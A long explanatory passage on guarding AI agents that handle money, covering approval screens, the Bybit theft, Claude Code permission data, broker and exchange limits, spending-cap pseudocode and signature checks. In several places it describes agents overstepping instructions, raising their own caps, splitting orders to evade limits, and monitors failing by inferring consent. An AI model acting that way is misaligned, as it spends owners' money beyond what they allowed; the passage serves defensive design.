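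The order system couldn't have compared the order with what the trader intended, because nobody had entered the intended value of $58 million anywhere. But an AI agent usually receives its instructions in writing, so an approval screen can show the original request next to the transaction.

### Bybit: three signatures on a false screen

Citigroup's trader overlooked a correct total. The problem at Bybit was harder to catch because the website its approvers relied on showed them a different transaction from the one they were signing.

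Bybit kept much of its ether in a cold wallet, which means that the keys stay offline. The wallet used software from a provider called Safe and required signatures from three of six authorised people. On 21 February 2025, three of them approved what looked like a routine transfer to another Bybit wallet, and thieves took about $1.46 billion. Rivas, Santos and Sanz (2025), in *In-Depth Technical Analysis of the Bybit Hack*, reconstruct the attack:

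1. The thieves, whom the FBI linked to North Korea, broke into a Safe developer's computer and altered the code of Safe's website.
2. The site worked normally for other customers. When a Bybit signer approved a transfer, the altered code replaced it with a different transaction just before sending it to the device that held the signer's key.
3. The signer approved the transaction on the device. The code then put the original details back, so the next signer probably also saw the intended transfer on the website.
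4. Once they had three signatures, the thieves submitted the substituted transaction. It replaced the program controlling the wallet with one they had written, which let them empty it.

The smart contract checked the signatures, and they were genuine. The Safe Ecosystem Foundation (2025) reported that outside researchers had found no vulnerability in Safe's contracts.

Ben Zhou, Bybit's chief executive, was the last to sign. According to Cyfrin's *Case Study Bybit Hack*, he checked the website's address and the payee shown on the site, and both appeared correct. He admitted that he "didn't check fully" the details on his hardware wallet, the device holding his key. Thirty minutes later, Bybit's finance chief called to say that all the ether was gone, according to *A $1.5 billion hack* (2025), a New York Times report reprinted in the Oman Observer.

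Zhou might not have caught the substitution even if he had checked. Rivas and colleagues compare how the real and false transactions would have looked in common wallets. Both consist mainly of addresses and long strings of characters. The most important difference was that the "operation" field had changed from 0 to 1, which lets another contract's code run with the wallet's powers. Even a signer who knew this could have approved it, because Bybit had signed a legitimate transaction of the same type in January. Some hardware wallets can't display these fields, so users have to sign without seeing them.

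The second and third signatures added little protection because all three signers depended on the same website. Sikder (2025), in *Bybit $1.4 Billion Breach Linked to Safe Wallet Vulnerability, Investigation Finds*, reports that investigators found the altered code in the signers' browsers. CertiK's *Bybit Incident Technical Analysis* describes a similar theft four months earlier, in which thieves took about $50 million from Radiant Capital, a crypto lender, after infecting several developers' computers. The developers had checked the website and run simulations, but neither revealed the false transaction.

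### How often people approve, and what they miss

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's answer too readily. In the experiment by Greubel and colleagues, a chatbot led many investors to choose the worse of two index funds, which is strong evidence of this bias in a financial decision. But those investors were choosing a product, while an approver has to spot one bad request among many good ones. The best data on that task comes from programming, where agents have been sending permission requests on a large scale.

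Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, can ask its user before it runs a command or changes a file. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that users accepted 93% of these requests. By August 2026 the figure was 97%, according to the company's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Most of the commands were probably harmless, so these rates don't prove that users were careless. The same users rejected 39% of the plans that Claude presented for approval. Some of those rejections must reflect taste rather than danger, but they show that people do push back when asked about something they can understand and care about.

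Anthropic also ran an experiment with 1,053 paid testers. Partway through a coding session, the researchers replaced one permission request with a clearly dangerous command and recorded whether the tester approved it. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests. An automated AI check blocked 89% of the same commands.

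Anthropic was about to make that automatic check the default, so it had an interest in the result. The testers were also working on projects that weren't their own, and someone approving a payment from their own savings would probably be more careful. But the approvers at Citigroup and Bybit had far more at stake than the testers, and they still missed the problem.

The experiment also suggests that a tired person adds little to a good automatic check. The testers caught only 6 of the 116 dangerous commands that the check let through. They would have caught about 16 if their refusals had been unrelated to the check's, so the commands it missed were apparently harder for people to catch too.

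In an earlier test on 52 real cases in which Claude had gone beyond its instructions, the automatic check missed 17%. Anthropic found that in most of the misses it examined, the check had detected the danger but wrongly inferred that the user had consented. A payment check could make the same mistake by treating yesterday's approval of $200 to a supplier as permission to send $2,000 today.

Many users respond to frequent approval requests by turning them off, which can leave the owner with no review at all. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* reports on an Anthropic study in which new users approved everything automatically in about 20% of sessions, while users with about 750 sessions of experience did so in more than 40%.

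### What 200 requests a day do to attention

Suppose an agent sends its owner 200 requests a day and each one gets 30 seconds. That takes 6,000 seconds, or 100 minutes. Thirty seconds is enough to read an amount and a name, but not to find an invoice and compare the bank details. If software sends only the riskiest 2% to the owner, the same 100 minutes allow 50 times as much attention per request:

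| Share sent to a person | Requests a day | Time available for each |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 200 | 30 seconds |
| 8.5% | 17 | About 6 minutes |
| 2% | 4 | 25 minutes |

Few payments need 25 minutes. At five minutes each, the owner would finish in 20 minutes and save 80 minutes a day.

The other 196 requests then get no human review, so effective approval depends on how well the software selects requests for the owner to review. The share of bad requests the owner stops equals the share the software sends them multiplied by the share of those they catch. If the software sends 89% of the bad requests and the owner catches 60% of those, the owner stops 53% of all bad requests, about four times the testers' 13.6%. With the same software, the owner would do better than the testers by catching just over 15% of the bad requests they see.

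The 60% is an assumption, and fewer requests won't automatically produce it. Anthropic's testers missed most of the dangerous commands even early in their sessions, before fatigue could explain much. To reach it, the owner has to use the extra minutes to look at something the agent didn't write.

Sending fewer requests for human approval reduces false alarms but can let more dangerous actions through. A fast version of Anthropic's check flagged 8.5% of harmless actions and missed 6.6% of dangerous ones. The full version flagged 0.4% of harmless actions but missed 17% of dangerous ones. With 200 requests a day, the fast version would raise about 17 false alarms and the full version about one. The rates will differ for payments, but an owner can measure them by running the software on past transactions.

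It also helps to send the owner a few random requests from those that the software considers safe. Four a day would reveal a common fault fairly soon, but they are much less useful against rare faults. If one of the 196 requests considered safe each day were bad, the sample would take 49 days on average to include one.

### Is a human in the loop realistic?

In *Agents of change*, a speech given on 30 June, Bank of England deputy governor Sarah Breeden (2026) called it "unlikely to be realistic" to have a person oversee every action an agent takes. She expects agents to carry out whole tasks for consumers, such as booking a holiday or refilling a fridge, and financial firms to let agents devise and execute trades. She argued that existing rules weren't written for this and that more sophisticated governance and accountability may be necessary. Regulators and industry, she said, still have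 to work out how people consent to multiple transactions and who is liable for mistaken ones.

The approval data supports her view. A person who approves 97% of requests and misses most of the dangerous ones adds little safety but may still be blamed when something goes wrong. Resilient Cyber's *The Human in the Loop Illusion* draws a similar conclusion from the 93% figure.

However, Breeden's claim is about *all* agent actions, which leaves room for requiring human approval of some. The case for approval is strongest where transfers are final, because it is the last chance to prevent a loss. Citigroup could buy back the shares it had sold by mistake, and lost only about 3% of their value. After the Bybit theft, by contrast, investigators had frozen or recovered about $40 million, according to *Behind the Bybit Crypto Theft* in Communications of the ACM. That is less than 3% of what the thieves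 took.

A simple calculation shows how much this matters. Let *p* be the probability that a transaction is bad, *c* the probability that the reviewer catches a bad one, *L* the loss if it goes through, and *r* the cost of the review. Reviewing is worthwhile if *p* × *c* × *L* is greater than *r*. Suppose a five-minute review costs $5, one transaction in 1,000 is bad, and the reviewer catches half of the bad ones:

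- For a final transfer, the loss is the full amount, so review pays for itself above $10,000.
- For a share trade that costs 3% to undo, it pays for itself above about $333,000.
- For a final transfer to a new payee, where perhaps one in 50 is bad, it pays for itself above $500.

By this calculation, nobody should review a five-cent payment for data, and a company should review nearly every large transfer to a stranger. This assumes that the owner can afford the occasional loss. An owner who can't should review smaller amounts too.

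An automatic check shouldn't replace human approval, even though it caught far more than people did in Anthropic's experiment, because it can assess only the information it receives. A person can phone the supplier on a number from last year's contract and ask whether its bank details have changed. Anthropic, despite its interest in selling autonomous agents, still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

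Three people approved the irreversible transfer in the Bybit theft, but none of them compared the transaction with a readable record from a source the thieves didn't control. The theft is therefore a good argument against relying on signatures alone, but a weaker argument against human approval.

### Designing the gate

The approval screen should come from the bank, the broker or separate software, because an agent that has made a mistake or read a prompt injection could otherwise describe a bad payment as a good one. For the $200 invoice, it might look like this:

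| Line on the screen | Example | Source |
|---|---|---|
| What you asked for | Pay Hill Printing's July invoice, $200 | The owner's saved message |
| What will happen | $2,000 goes to an account ending in 4471 | The payment data |
| What differs | Ten times the amount; an account you have never paid | Fixed code that compares the payment with the request and past payments |
| Can you undo it? | Probably not | The rules of the payment system |
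| If you do nothing | The payment expires in 24 hours | The gate's settings |

The last line matters because a request that goes through when nobody answers doesn't require approval. The owner should also be able to refuse one payment without cancelling the others. Citigroup's trader could only override every soft warning or cancel the entire basket, so heeding even one warning meant giving up every trade in it.

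**Thresholds.** The calculation above gives a starting point for the amount that triggers a review. The threshold should be lower for new payees. The software should apply the threshold to the total sent to each payee over a period, since an agent could otherwise split $10,000 into ten payments of $1,000. It should also combine related warnings and put the largest problem first.

**Two approvers.** If two people each catch 60% of bad transactions independently, only 16% get past both. The benefit shrinks if each relies on the other. Yang and colleagues' experiment at a German bank suggests that this is a real risk, because customers followed an AI's advice more closely when a banker had the final say. The benefit disappears if both approvers look at the same screen and it shows false details. One approver could check the invoice while the other checks the payee's details on another device.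 Neither should see the other's decision before making their own.

A waiting period gives people time to catch a mistake, but it helps only if a person or program examines the transaction before it goes through. Bybit learned of the theft after the ether had left, so an hour's delay alone would not have helped. Delays can also do harm, as when Moonwell had to wait five days to correct a price. A gate should therefore delay actions that add risk, such as paying a new recipient, but let people immediately cancel a payment or stop the agent.

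**A separate device.** An approver who confirms a payment on the same computer that runs the agent could be looking at a false screen. With a share order, the broker's app on a phone is a simple alternative. Blockchain transactions are harder. Trail of Bits' *Implement EIP-7730 today* (2025) lists what a careful signer has to do:

1. Check on the main computer that the transaction data matches the intended action.
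2. Compare the transaction's hash, or fingerprint, on that computer with the one on the hardware wallet.
3. Check both the hash and the decoded data again on a second computer.

Trail of Bits, a security firm, considers it impossible for users to manually check every transaction. At ten minutes per check, 200 transactions would take more than 33 hours, while four would take 40 minutes. The firm recommends a standard that lets hardware wallets show transactions in readable form. Rivas and colleagues also suggest a simpler wallet contract, to make readable messages easier to produce, and an internal service that compares each transaction with fixed policies.

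**Planted errors.** An owner can add bad requests on purpose to find out how many an approver catches. Airport security services similarly insert images of weapons into X-rays of real bags. The planted requests should resemble plausible mistakes and frauds, such as an extra zero, a duplicate invoice, or a supplier's name with a stranger's bank account. The approver should know that the company does this, but not when.

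Approving a planted request must not lose money. Anthropic's experiment changed only the text on the screen, so approving the request ran nothing dangerous. A payment system can discard the planted request after recording the reviewer's answer. If the approval is a blockchain signature, the planted transaction should pay an address the company owns.

An approver who sees four real requests a day and one planted request a week will have judged only 20 planted requests after 20 weeks. Catching 18 of them would be encouraging, but the approver's true detection rate could still be anywhere from 68% to 99% (at 95% confidence). It could be lower for real fraud, because a thief may prepare a more convincing request than the company's testers do. If the approver misses many planted errors, the company should first look at the approval screen and the approver's workload. Punishing the approver would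 encourage them to refuse good payments and teach the company little about why they missed bad ones.

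## Setting limits that the AI cannot change

If a person reviews only 4 of an agent's 200 daily requests, software has to keep the other 196 from doing serious damage. An instruction in the prompt can't do this. The agent Lobstar Wilde gave away all its tokens even though its owner had told it to make no mistakes. A limit is reliable only if the component that enforces it takes no instructions from the model and doesn't share the model's credentials.

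If the program that enforces the limits reads the agent's explanation before deciding, a prompt injection that fooled the agent may fool the program too. If the agent can use the login that sets the limits, it can raise them. This could happen without any attack, since an agent trying to pay a $2,000 bill under a $200 cap may raise the cap to finish its task.

Companies often advertise limits without making clear where they are enforced. The News International's *Your AI agent can now trade your money* (2026) reports that Coinbase for Agents, launched in June, lets AI assistants trade and pay within limits the user sets. Users of any such product should find out whether the account refuses transactions that exceed a limit, because an agent can ignore a limit that exists only in the chat. LexBlog's *Agents at the Gate* (2026) describes Robinhood's separate account for agents, which enforces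 limits whatever the model does.

### From proposal to execution

Suppose an agent wants to pay a supplier $200 in USDC. A separate program acts as the approval gate and holds the signing key. The checks then run in this order:

1. The agent sends the gate a proposal with the token, the amount and the payee. It has no key, so it can't do anything else.
2. The gate reads those fields and ignores any explanation that comes with them.
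3. The gate looks up the price, the balance and recent spending from its own sources.
4. It compares the proposal with the owner's limits. If the proposal passes, the gate reserves the amount so that another agent can't use the same part of the budget.
5. If the payment needs human approval, the gate asks the owner. It then repeats the checks, because the price or balance may have changed in the meantime.
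6. The gate signs the data it checked. It doesn't accept a new version from the agent at this point.
7. The wallet's smart contract applies its own limits. For a share order, the broker and the exchange do this.
8. The gate compares the result with what it signed, and stops further payments if they differ.

The gate should run on a different machine from the agent, or at least under a different user account. Many agents can run commands and edit files, so if the gate's settings are in a file on the same laptop, the agent may be able to raise the cap from 200 to 2,000.

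### Limits at brokers and exchanges

Financial regulators required limits of this kind long before language models could trade. The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/589* (2016), usually called RTS 6 (for "regulatory technical standard"), requires firms that trade by algorithm to have several pre-trade controls, each of which deals with a different mistake.

A maximum order size blocks unusually large orders. RTS 6 requires one maximum for an order's value and another for its volume, such as the number of shares. The software can enforce the volume maximum even if the price feed fails, because checking volume doesn't require a price. Neither maximum stops an agent from placing many small orders.

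A price band, which RTS 6 calls a price collar, blocks orders priced too far from a reference price. With Ford at $10 and a band of 5%, the broker would refuse an order to buy at $10.60. The band doesn't stop an agent from buying the wrong stock at a fair price, and it may block a sale the owner wants when the price is falling fast.

A message limit counts new orders, changes and cancellations. It catches an agent stuck in a loop, but a limit of ten messages an hour would still allow 65 bad orders in a normal trading session. RTS 6 also requires a control that counts how often a strategy has been repeated and, after a set number of repetitions, shuts the system down until a designated employee turns it back on. Such a control could have stopped Knight Capital's router long before the 45 minutes were up.

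Credit limits cap what a customer could end up owing the broker, and position limits cap how much of an asset an account may hold. These are the most important controls for an agent that can borrow. The owner will miss some opportunities, since an agent at its position limit can't buy more even when buying would be a good idea.

Exchanges also run their own checks. The FCA's *Article 20 Pre-trade and post-trade controls* requires trading venues to use price collars and block orders of unusually large value or volume. But an exchange sets its maximum order size for the whole market, so an order that wastes someone's entire $5,000 account would be far below it.

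The *Supervisory Briefing on Algorithmic Trading in the EU* (February 2026), from the EU's markets regulator, the European Securities and Markets Authority (ESMA), explains how firms should apply RTS 6. It recommends that a trader have to do something deliberate, such as retyping the order, to override a soft block like those at Citigroup. A trader shouldn't be able to get around a hard block by changing its settings or splitting the order into smaller pieces.

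The difference between the two matters even more for AI agents. Retyping an order makes a person stop and think, but an agent can do it instantly. A soft block therefore does not really limit an agent unless a person must approve the override. An agent may also split an order without being told to, because dividing a $1,000 purchase into five is a sensible response to the error message "maximum $200".

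ESMA expects firms to check both the original order and the smaller orders it is split into. When a program sends the smaller orders automatically, the firm must also compare their running total with the original order, to catch a program stuck in a loop. An agent's owner can apply the same rule by recording the task's total budget at the start and counting every order toward it.

Sometimes the owner will want to make a transaction that a hard block has stopped. RTS 6 allows a firm to override the block for a specific trade in exceptional circumstances, after the risk department has verified the trade and a designated person has authorised it. The limit stays the same. An individual owner can do likewise by approving a single $2,000 payment and leaving the cap at $200.

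### Who must set limits when the agent belongs to the customer

In the United States, the main rule is Rule 15c3-5, the Market Access Rule, which the Securities and Exchange Commission introduced in SEC's *Risk Management Controls for Brokers or Dealers with Market Access* (2010). The text in Code of Federal Regulations' *17 CFR § 240.15c3–5* (2011) requires a broker with direct access to an exchange to reject orders that:

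- exceed a credit limit set in advance for each customer, or a capital limit for the broker's own trading;
- exceed appropriate limits on price or size, whether individually or over a short period;
- look like duplicates.

The broker must keep these financial controls under its "direct and exclusive control" and review their effectiveness at least once a year. Its chief executive must certify them annually. The requirement for exclusive control is close to the principle that an AI agent shouldn't control its own limits, though in 2010 the SEC was worried about customers and their trading programs.

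The rule covers orders from AI agents. The SEC staff's *Responses to Frequently Asked Questions Concerning Risk Management Controls* (2014) says the controls apply to all orders, whether a trader enters them by hand or a computer generates them. It also rejects "chase and cancel", in which the broker sends a bad order to the exchange and immediately tries to cancel it. The broker must block the order before it reaches the exchange.

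However, the rule limits the *broker's* financial exposure. A customer who trades only with their own $5,000 can lose all of it on foolish purchases without costing the broker anything. The rule would block a $50,000 order from that account but would do little to stop 25 bad orders of $200 each.

The duty also falls only on the broker that has access to the exchange. According to SEC staff, the rule doesn't apply to a smaller broker that sends all its orders through a larger one. The larger broker sets a credit limit for the smaller broker as a whole and doesn't have to set one for each of the smaller broker's customers. Someone whose AI agent trades through the smaller broker may therefore have no individual limit under this rule.

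In the EU, RTS 6 applies to investment firms that trade by algorithm or give clients direct electronic access to a market. Direct access means the client controls the exact fraction of a second at which an order is sent (ESMA, *Direct Electronic Access (DEA) and algorithmic trading*, 2017). A firm that provides this access must apply its own controls to every client order, and only the firm may change the settings of those controls. A customer who connects Claude to an ordinary retail account probably can't control timing that precisely.

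The broker may still be responsible. ESMA considers trading algorithmic if a computer chooses any part of the order, such as its price, quantity or timing, even if a person must authorise the order before it goes out. If one party's algorithm starts an order and another party executes it, ESMA holds the executing party responsible. If only one of them is an investment firm, that firm is responsible. By this reasoning, the broker must apply RTS 6 to orders from a private customer's agent.

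But ESMA's example involves two firms, and its briefing isn't binding. Christiana Aristidou, a lawyer interviewed in *Getting to Know your (AI) Agent* (Adoni, 2026), thinks some agents could fall under the current rules on algorithmic trading, depending on what they are allowed to decide. Under the EU's general rules for investment firms, ESMA still expects brokers outside RTS 6 to have controls against mistaken orders, and it suggests price collars and maximum order values.

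It is less clear whether a broker must protect customers from their own agents. On 23 June, Foster and Sherman (2026) and other members of the US Congress wrote to the SEC to ask whether it had required or recommended guardrails such as limits on funding, positions and order size, and whether a customer's use of an outside agent reduces the broker's obligations. They requested answers by 31 July, but elmerdata.ai (2026), in *Why Is the SEC So Silent About Agentic Trading?*, found no public reply by 13 August. Robinhood told Adoni that customers are "solely responsible" for how their agents are built and what they do. That statement can't cancel the broker's duties under Rule 15c3-5, but those duties wouldn't protect the customer's $5,000. Owners should therefore set their own limits and treat the broker's as a backup.

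### Limits in blockchain wallets

With an ordinary blockchain wallet, the network accepts any transaction with a correct signature, so only the software that controls the key can enforce a limit. A smart account is a wallet that is itself a smart contract, so its code can reject a transaction even when the signature is correct. According to Algithami, standards such as ERC-4337, which supports these accounts on Ethereum, separate the authority to transact from ownership of a key.

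| Control | What it stops | What it misses | What it costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Several required signers | A theft with one stolen key | Signers who all rely on the same false information | Delay, and locked funds if signers lose too many keys |
| Spending cap in a smart account | Large transfers and fast draining | Losses below the cap, and bad trades | Higher network fees; a bug in the account's code could lose everything |
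| Short-lived key with narrow permissions | Use of an old stolen key, or of a current one for other purposes | Mistakes within the permissions | Regular renewal by the owner |
| List of allowed payees and contracts | Payments to strangers | Overpaying a listed payee | Upkeep, and a wait before paying anyone new |
| Time delay | Bad transactions that someone notices in time | Bad transactions that nobody examines | Slower payments, including urgent ones |

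A **2-of-3 account** needs signatures from any two of its three keys. The agent might hold one key, an independent program that checks limits another, and the owner the third. The agent and the program can make routine payments together, and the owner and the program can move the money if the agent fails. This protection disappears if two of the keys are on the same server, because anyone who breaks into it gets both.

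Requiring more signatures also makes it harder to pay. If each signer is available 90% of the time, independently of the others, at least two of three are available 97.2% of the time, but all three only 72.9% of the time. As an alternative, Algithami describes splitting a single key into shares and requiring several of them for a signature.

**Spending caps.** A smart account can add up its own transfers and block any that would exceed a daily cap, but it can count only transfers that pass through its code. In an x402 payment, the USDC contract moves the money directly, so the account can't update its running total. The service that signs for the agent therefore has to keep the count.

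That service should count each payment towards the limit when it signs it, because an agent could otherwise collect 50 signed authorisations for $200 each before the first one appears on the blockchain. RTS 6 similarly requires firms to count share orders towards their limits as soon as they send them.

The owner can give the agent a key that expires after 24 hours and can spend only USDC, up to $1,000 in total. A thief who steals it can take at most what remains of the $1,000. With a key that lasts a month and has a cap of $1,000 a day, a thief could take about $30,000 if nobody notices. The expiry date doesn't limit the loss if the agent can renew the key, so renewal has to require a credential the agent doesn't have.

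**Allowed payees and contracts.** Putting a contract on the allowlist is riskier than adding a supplier, because many trading contracts let the sender choose who receives the purchased tokens. An agent could use an approved contract to pay a stranger. The allowlist should therefore specify which functions the agent may call and require the tokens to go to the owner's wallet.

**Time delays.** A delay is impractical for a five-cent x402 payment, since the agent is waiting for the data it is buying. Delays are much more useful for changes to the limits. The account could make the owner wait 24 hours before raising a cap or adding a payee, but let them lower a cap at once. A thief with the owner's key would also have to wait, and the owner, if alerted, could cancel the change. The delay must also apply to replacing the account's code. The Bybit thieves replaced the program that controlled the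 wallet, so they didn't need to get around a spending cap.

### How a cap can fail

A cap can be outside the agent's reach and still allow far more than the owner intended.

The first problem is units. Blockchains store token amounts as whole numbers, at a scale that varies by token. USDC has six decimal places, so the ledger records $200 as 200,000,000 units. Many other tokens have 18. If a programmer sets a $200 cap for USDC but uses 18 decimal places, the cap becomes $200 trillion. Using six decimal places for an 18-decimal token would block every payment, and the owner would notice on the first day. A cap that is too high causes no error messages and appears to work until the agent makes an expensive mistake.

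Prices cause similar problems. A cap of 200 tokens is worth $200 when the token costs $1, but $10,000 if the price rises to $50. Setting the cap in dollars fixes this only if the software uses the right price. When Moonwell's software valued a $2,200 token at $1.12, a $200 cap based on that price would have allowed about 178 tokens, worth more than $390,000. A negative price is worse because it puts the calculated value below any maximum. Citigroup's software, for example, used a price of −1 when its data feed was down.

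The second problem is repetition. A cap of $200 per payment still lets an agent spend $40,000 a day by making 200 payments, so the owner also needs a cap on the total.

The third problem arises when several agents share an account. If the owner can afford to lose $1,000 a day and gives each of five agents a daily cap of $1,000, together they can spend $5,000 a day. Capping each agent at $200 keeps the total at $1,000, but an agent with a $300 bill then can't pay it even if the other four have spent nothing. According to SEC staff, US brokers can similarly set a separate limit for each exchange if the limits add up to the customer's overall credit limit.

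A shared budget is more flexible but needs careful programming. If the agents have already spent $800 and two of them propose $200 payments at the same moment, the software might check both against the $800 and approve both, bringing the total to $1,200 and exceeding the budget. To prevent this, the software has to finish recording one payment before it checks the next. Accounts on different blockchains can't easily share a running total, so they need either separate, smaller caps or one signing service that tracks spending across all of them.

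This rule deals with all three problems:

```
MAX_PAYMENT = $200
MAX_24_HOURS = $1,000 for all agents together

when an agent proposes (id, token, units, payee):
    if token or payee is not on the owner's list: refuse
    if units <= 0: refuse

    get price A and price B from independent sources
    if either is missing, <= 0 or over 60 seconds old: refuse
    if A and B differ by more than 2%: refuse
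    value = units / 10^decimals[token] * max(A, B)

    lock the shared record
        if id is already in the record: unlock and refuse
        total = all amounts signed or reserved in the last 24 hours
        if value > MAX_PAYMENT or total + value > MAX_24_HOURS:
            unlock and refuse
        reserve value under id
    unlock

    sign exactly this token, units and payee; expire in 10 minutes
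    cancel the reservation only if the payment can no longer happen
```

The owner sets the decimal scale for each token, and the agent can't change it. The gate uses the higher price because an underestimate would let too much money out. The `id` is a unique number that lets the gate reject repeats. The last line matters because, if the network is slow, a signed payment may still go through after the agent has given up on it, so its share of the budget has to stay reserved until the payment expires.

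This rule blocks payments whenever it lacks reliable data, so a broken price feed stops all of them. For most businesses, a late payment is better than a wrong one that nobody can reverse. A version for trading should still allow cancellations and sales that reduce the account's holdings, so that the owner can sell a falling stock even when the feed is broken. It also needs limits on holdings and borrowing.

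### Testing limits before launch

The tests should send proposals straight to the gate without using the model. A well-behaved model might never propose a $2,000 payment, in which case the test would say nothing about whether the gate could stop one. At a minimum, the owner should try:

- payments of exactly $200 and of $200.01;
- zero and negative amounts;
- one real payment of $1 in each token, to confirm the decimal scale;
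- a missing price, an old price and a price of −1;
- six payments of $200 in a row, the last of which the gate should refuse;
- two payments at the same instant when the budget has room for only one;
- a payment just after the gate restarts, in case it has forgotten the day's spending;
- an attempt to raise the cap with each credential the agent has.

The last test checks most directly whether the agent can change its limits. If any of its credentials lets it do so, the other results don't matter much.

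ESMA expects firms to test their pre-trade controls before using them, after any major change to the program that runs them, and after an incident that suggests they aren't working. It also considers repeating the tests good practice whenever a firm adjusts a limit. RTS 6 adds an annual stress test at twice the highest number of messages and twice the highest trading volume of the previous six months. An owner whose agents have never made more than 200 payments in a day could therefore try 400, because a slow shared record is most likely to cause trouble under heavy traffic.

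The gate is ordinary code, so it should treat a proposal of $200.01 the same way every time if the settings and records are the same. The model is harder to test because its output varies. Even if it makes no mistakes in 3,000 independent trials, its failure rate could still be as high as 0.1% (at 95% confidence). This limit is 3 divided by the number of trials, as with the share orders, because a model that fails 0.1% of the time has about a 5% chance of passing all 3,000 trials, or (1 − 0.001)³⁰⁰⁰. At 200 transactions a day, a 0.1% failure rate would mean one failure every five days on average.

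To show with the same confidence that the agent fails no more than once a year, the owner would need about 219,000 trials without a mistake. Few owners could run that many, and a cap on each payment is an easier way to limit the damage. Without a cap, the first failure could empty the account, but if no payment can exceed $200, an agent that makes a bad payment every five days loses at most $40 a day on average.

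The 3,000 trials also have to be independent. Running 30 test cases 100 times each produces 3,000 results but covers only 30 situations. If the 30 are a random sample of the situations that arise in use, and the model handles all of them correctly, it could still fail in up to 9.5% of situations in use.

Repeating the same case is still worthwhile because an agent that passes a test once may fail it the next time. Adoni reports that in recent trading contests, the AI models' decisions varied wildly even when they had the same instructions.

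Those contests mainly measured profit, which doesn't show whether a model obeyed its limits, so they are a poor substitute for a safety benchmark. The surveys by Algithami and by Mao and colleagues both propose safety benchmarks for agents that handle money. A useful benchmark for an owner would report how often an agent tries to exceed its authority separately from how often the surrounding software stops it. Otherwise, the owner couldn't tell whether a good score came from a careful model or from strict software, and wouldn't know which one they could safely replace.

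Even thorough tests can miss problems that appear only with real customers and prices. RTS 6 therefore requires firms to set limits before they deploy an algorithm on the number of assets it trades and markets it uses, the price, value and number of its orders, and its positions. The regulation's introduction calls for these limits to be "cautious" and for closer monitoring at the start.

ESMA also expects firms to record how often each control blocks an order. For an agent's owner, a sudden increase may mean that the agent is malfunctioning or that the business has outgrown the cap. A cap that has never blocked a payment may be working properly, or it may have been set far too high. A harmless test payment slightly above the intended limit will show which.

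## Checking that a signed payment permits only what was approved

The gate in the last section compares the token, the amount and the payee with the owner's limits before it signs. That is enough if the signature can make only one payment, but some signatures can do more, because their effect depends on the code of the contract that receives them. At Bybit, the signers relied on a screen that showed false information, but a signature can permit more than the owner approved even when the screen is accurate.

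### A permit for 25 USDC

*Signed, Valid, and Unauthorized* (You, Joshi and colleagues, 2026) describes a person who asks a shopping agent to buy a coffee subscription and allows it to pay a shop called Bean & Byte up to 25 USDC by Friday. The agent asks the wallet to sign a permit, a message that creates a token allowance without the owner having to send a transaction. The permit names the shop's address, 25 USDC, the right blockchain and a Friday deadline, all matching the request.

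However, the deadline only limits when someone may submit the permit to the USDC contract. It doesn't limit when someone may spend the allowance. The money could disappear like this:

1. On Monday, the wallet signs the permit. No money moves.
2. On Tuesday, the shop submits it. The USDC contract checks the signature and the deadline, and records that the shop may withdraw up to 25 USDC.
3. The order falls through, so the shop doesn't collect the money. Friday passes, but the allowance remains.
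4. A month later, a thief steals the shop's key and orders the USDC contract to move 25 USDC from the buyer's wallet to the thief's own address. The contract checks the allowance and the balance, and pays.

If the shop had collected its 25 USDC on Tuesday, it would have used up the allowance. The danger comes from unspent allowances, including those for orders the buyer has forgotten. The buyer can revoke an allowance, but has little reason to look for one after the deadline shown on the screen has passed.

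The usual x402 payment avoids this problem by using a different kind of signature, defined in the ERC-3009 standard. This signature fixes the recipient, the exact amount and the period in which the transfer itself must happen. With the same shop, amount and Friday deadline, it would permit only what the buyer approved.

### The test a signature has to pass

A mandate is a record of what a person authorised. You and colleagues define it as five items: a blockchain *c*, an asset *a*, a set of payees *Y*, a cap *κ* on the total, and a period from *t₀* to *t₁*. A series of transfers out of the wallet complies with the mandate if:

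- every transfer is on blockchain *c* and in asset *a*;
- every recipient is in *Y*;
- every transfer happens between *t₀* and *t₁*;
- the amounts add up to no more than *κ*.

The next step is to work out everything that anyone could do with the signed object, *σ*. The agent, the shop and the service that relays the payment may all be dishonest or hacked. The researchers call the set of all transfer series that could result the *authority closure* of the object, or Auth(*σ*). The object passes if every one of those series complies with the mandate *M*:

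Auth(*σ*) ⊆ Allowed(*M*)

In the coffee example, *c* is Base, *a* is USDC, *Y* contains only the shop's address, *κ* is 25 USDC and *t₁* is Friday. The permit allows a transfer of 25 USDC to a thief a month later. That possibility alone makes the permit fail the test, because the transfer would break the limits on both payee and time.

The test can reject a payment that the buyer probably wouldn't mind. For example, if the shop has its 25 USDC sent straight to its account at an exchange, the payment fails because the recipient isn't in *Y*. The researchers therefore also tried a relaxed version that lets a payee choose where its money goes. Only 60 of the 1,680 objects that failed the strict test passed the relaxed one. The coffee permit fails both versions because its allowance never expires.

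### Which signatures can pass

To satisfy a mandate with a list of payees, a cap and an expiry date, a signature must fix the payee and limit both the total and the time of the transfer. Some kinds of signature can't do all three, whatever the agent enters in the fields. Several entries in this table involve Permit2, a shared contract that moves tokens for users who have given it an allowance.

| What the wallet signs | Who can receive the money | When it can move | Can it pass? |
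|---|---|---|---|
| ERC-3009 authorisation | The signed address | Within the signed period | Yes |
| Permit2 payment through x402's own settlement contract | The signed address | Until the signed deadline | Yes |
| Delegation, which lets an agent operate a smart account | Depends on its restrictions | Depends on its restrictions | Yes, with the right restrictions |
| Ordinary allowance or permit | Anyone the spender chooses | Until the owner revokes it | No |
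| Permit2 allowance | Anyone the spender chooses | Until it expires | No |
| Permit2 transfer with no signed recipient | Anyone the spender chooses | Until the signed deadline | No |
| Ordinary transfer that the agent keeps to submit later | The signed address | Until someone submits it | No |
| Permission to install unknown code in the account | Anyone | At any time | No |

A "yes" means only that the object passes if its fields are right. An ERC-3009 authorisation to the wrong address still fails.

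Delegations need particular care. An owner might limit a delegation to one recipient but forget to restrict which functions the agent may call. The agent could then grant that recipient an allowance, which the recipient could spend anywhere. A delegation of 25 USDC a day also permits 175 USDC over a week, which is too much if the buyer approved 25 USDC in total.

The Permit2 payment passes this check only because of the code in x402's settlement contract. The wallet signs an extra field containing the shop's address, and the contract pays that address. A lookalike contract could accept the same field, ignore it and pay someone else. A wallet therefore needs to check which contract will use the signature.

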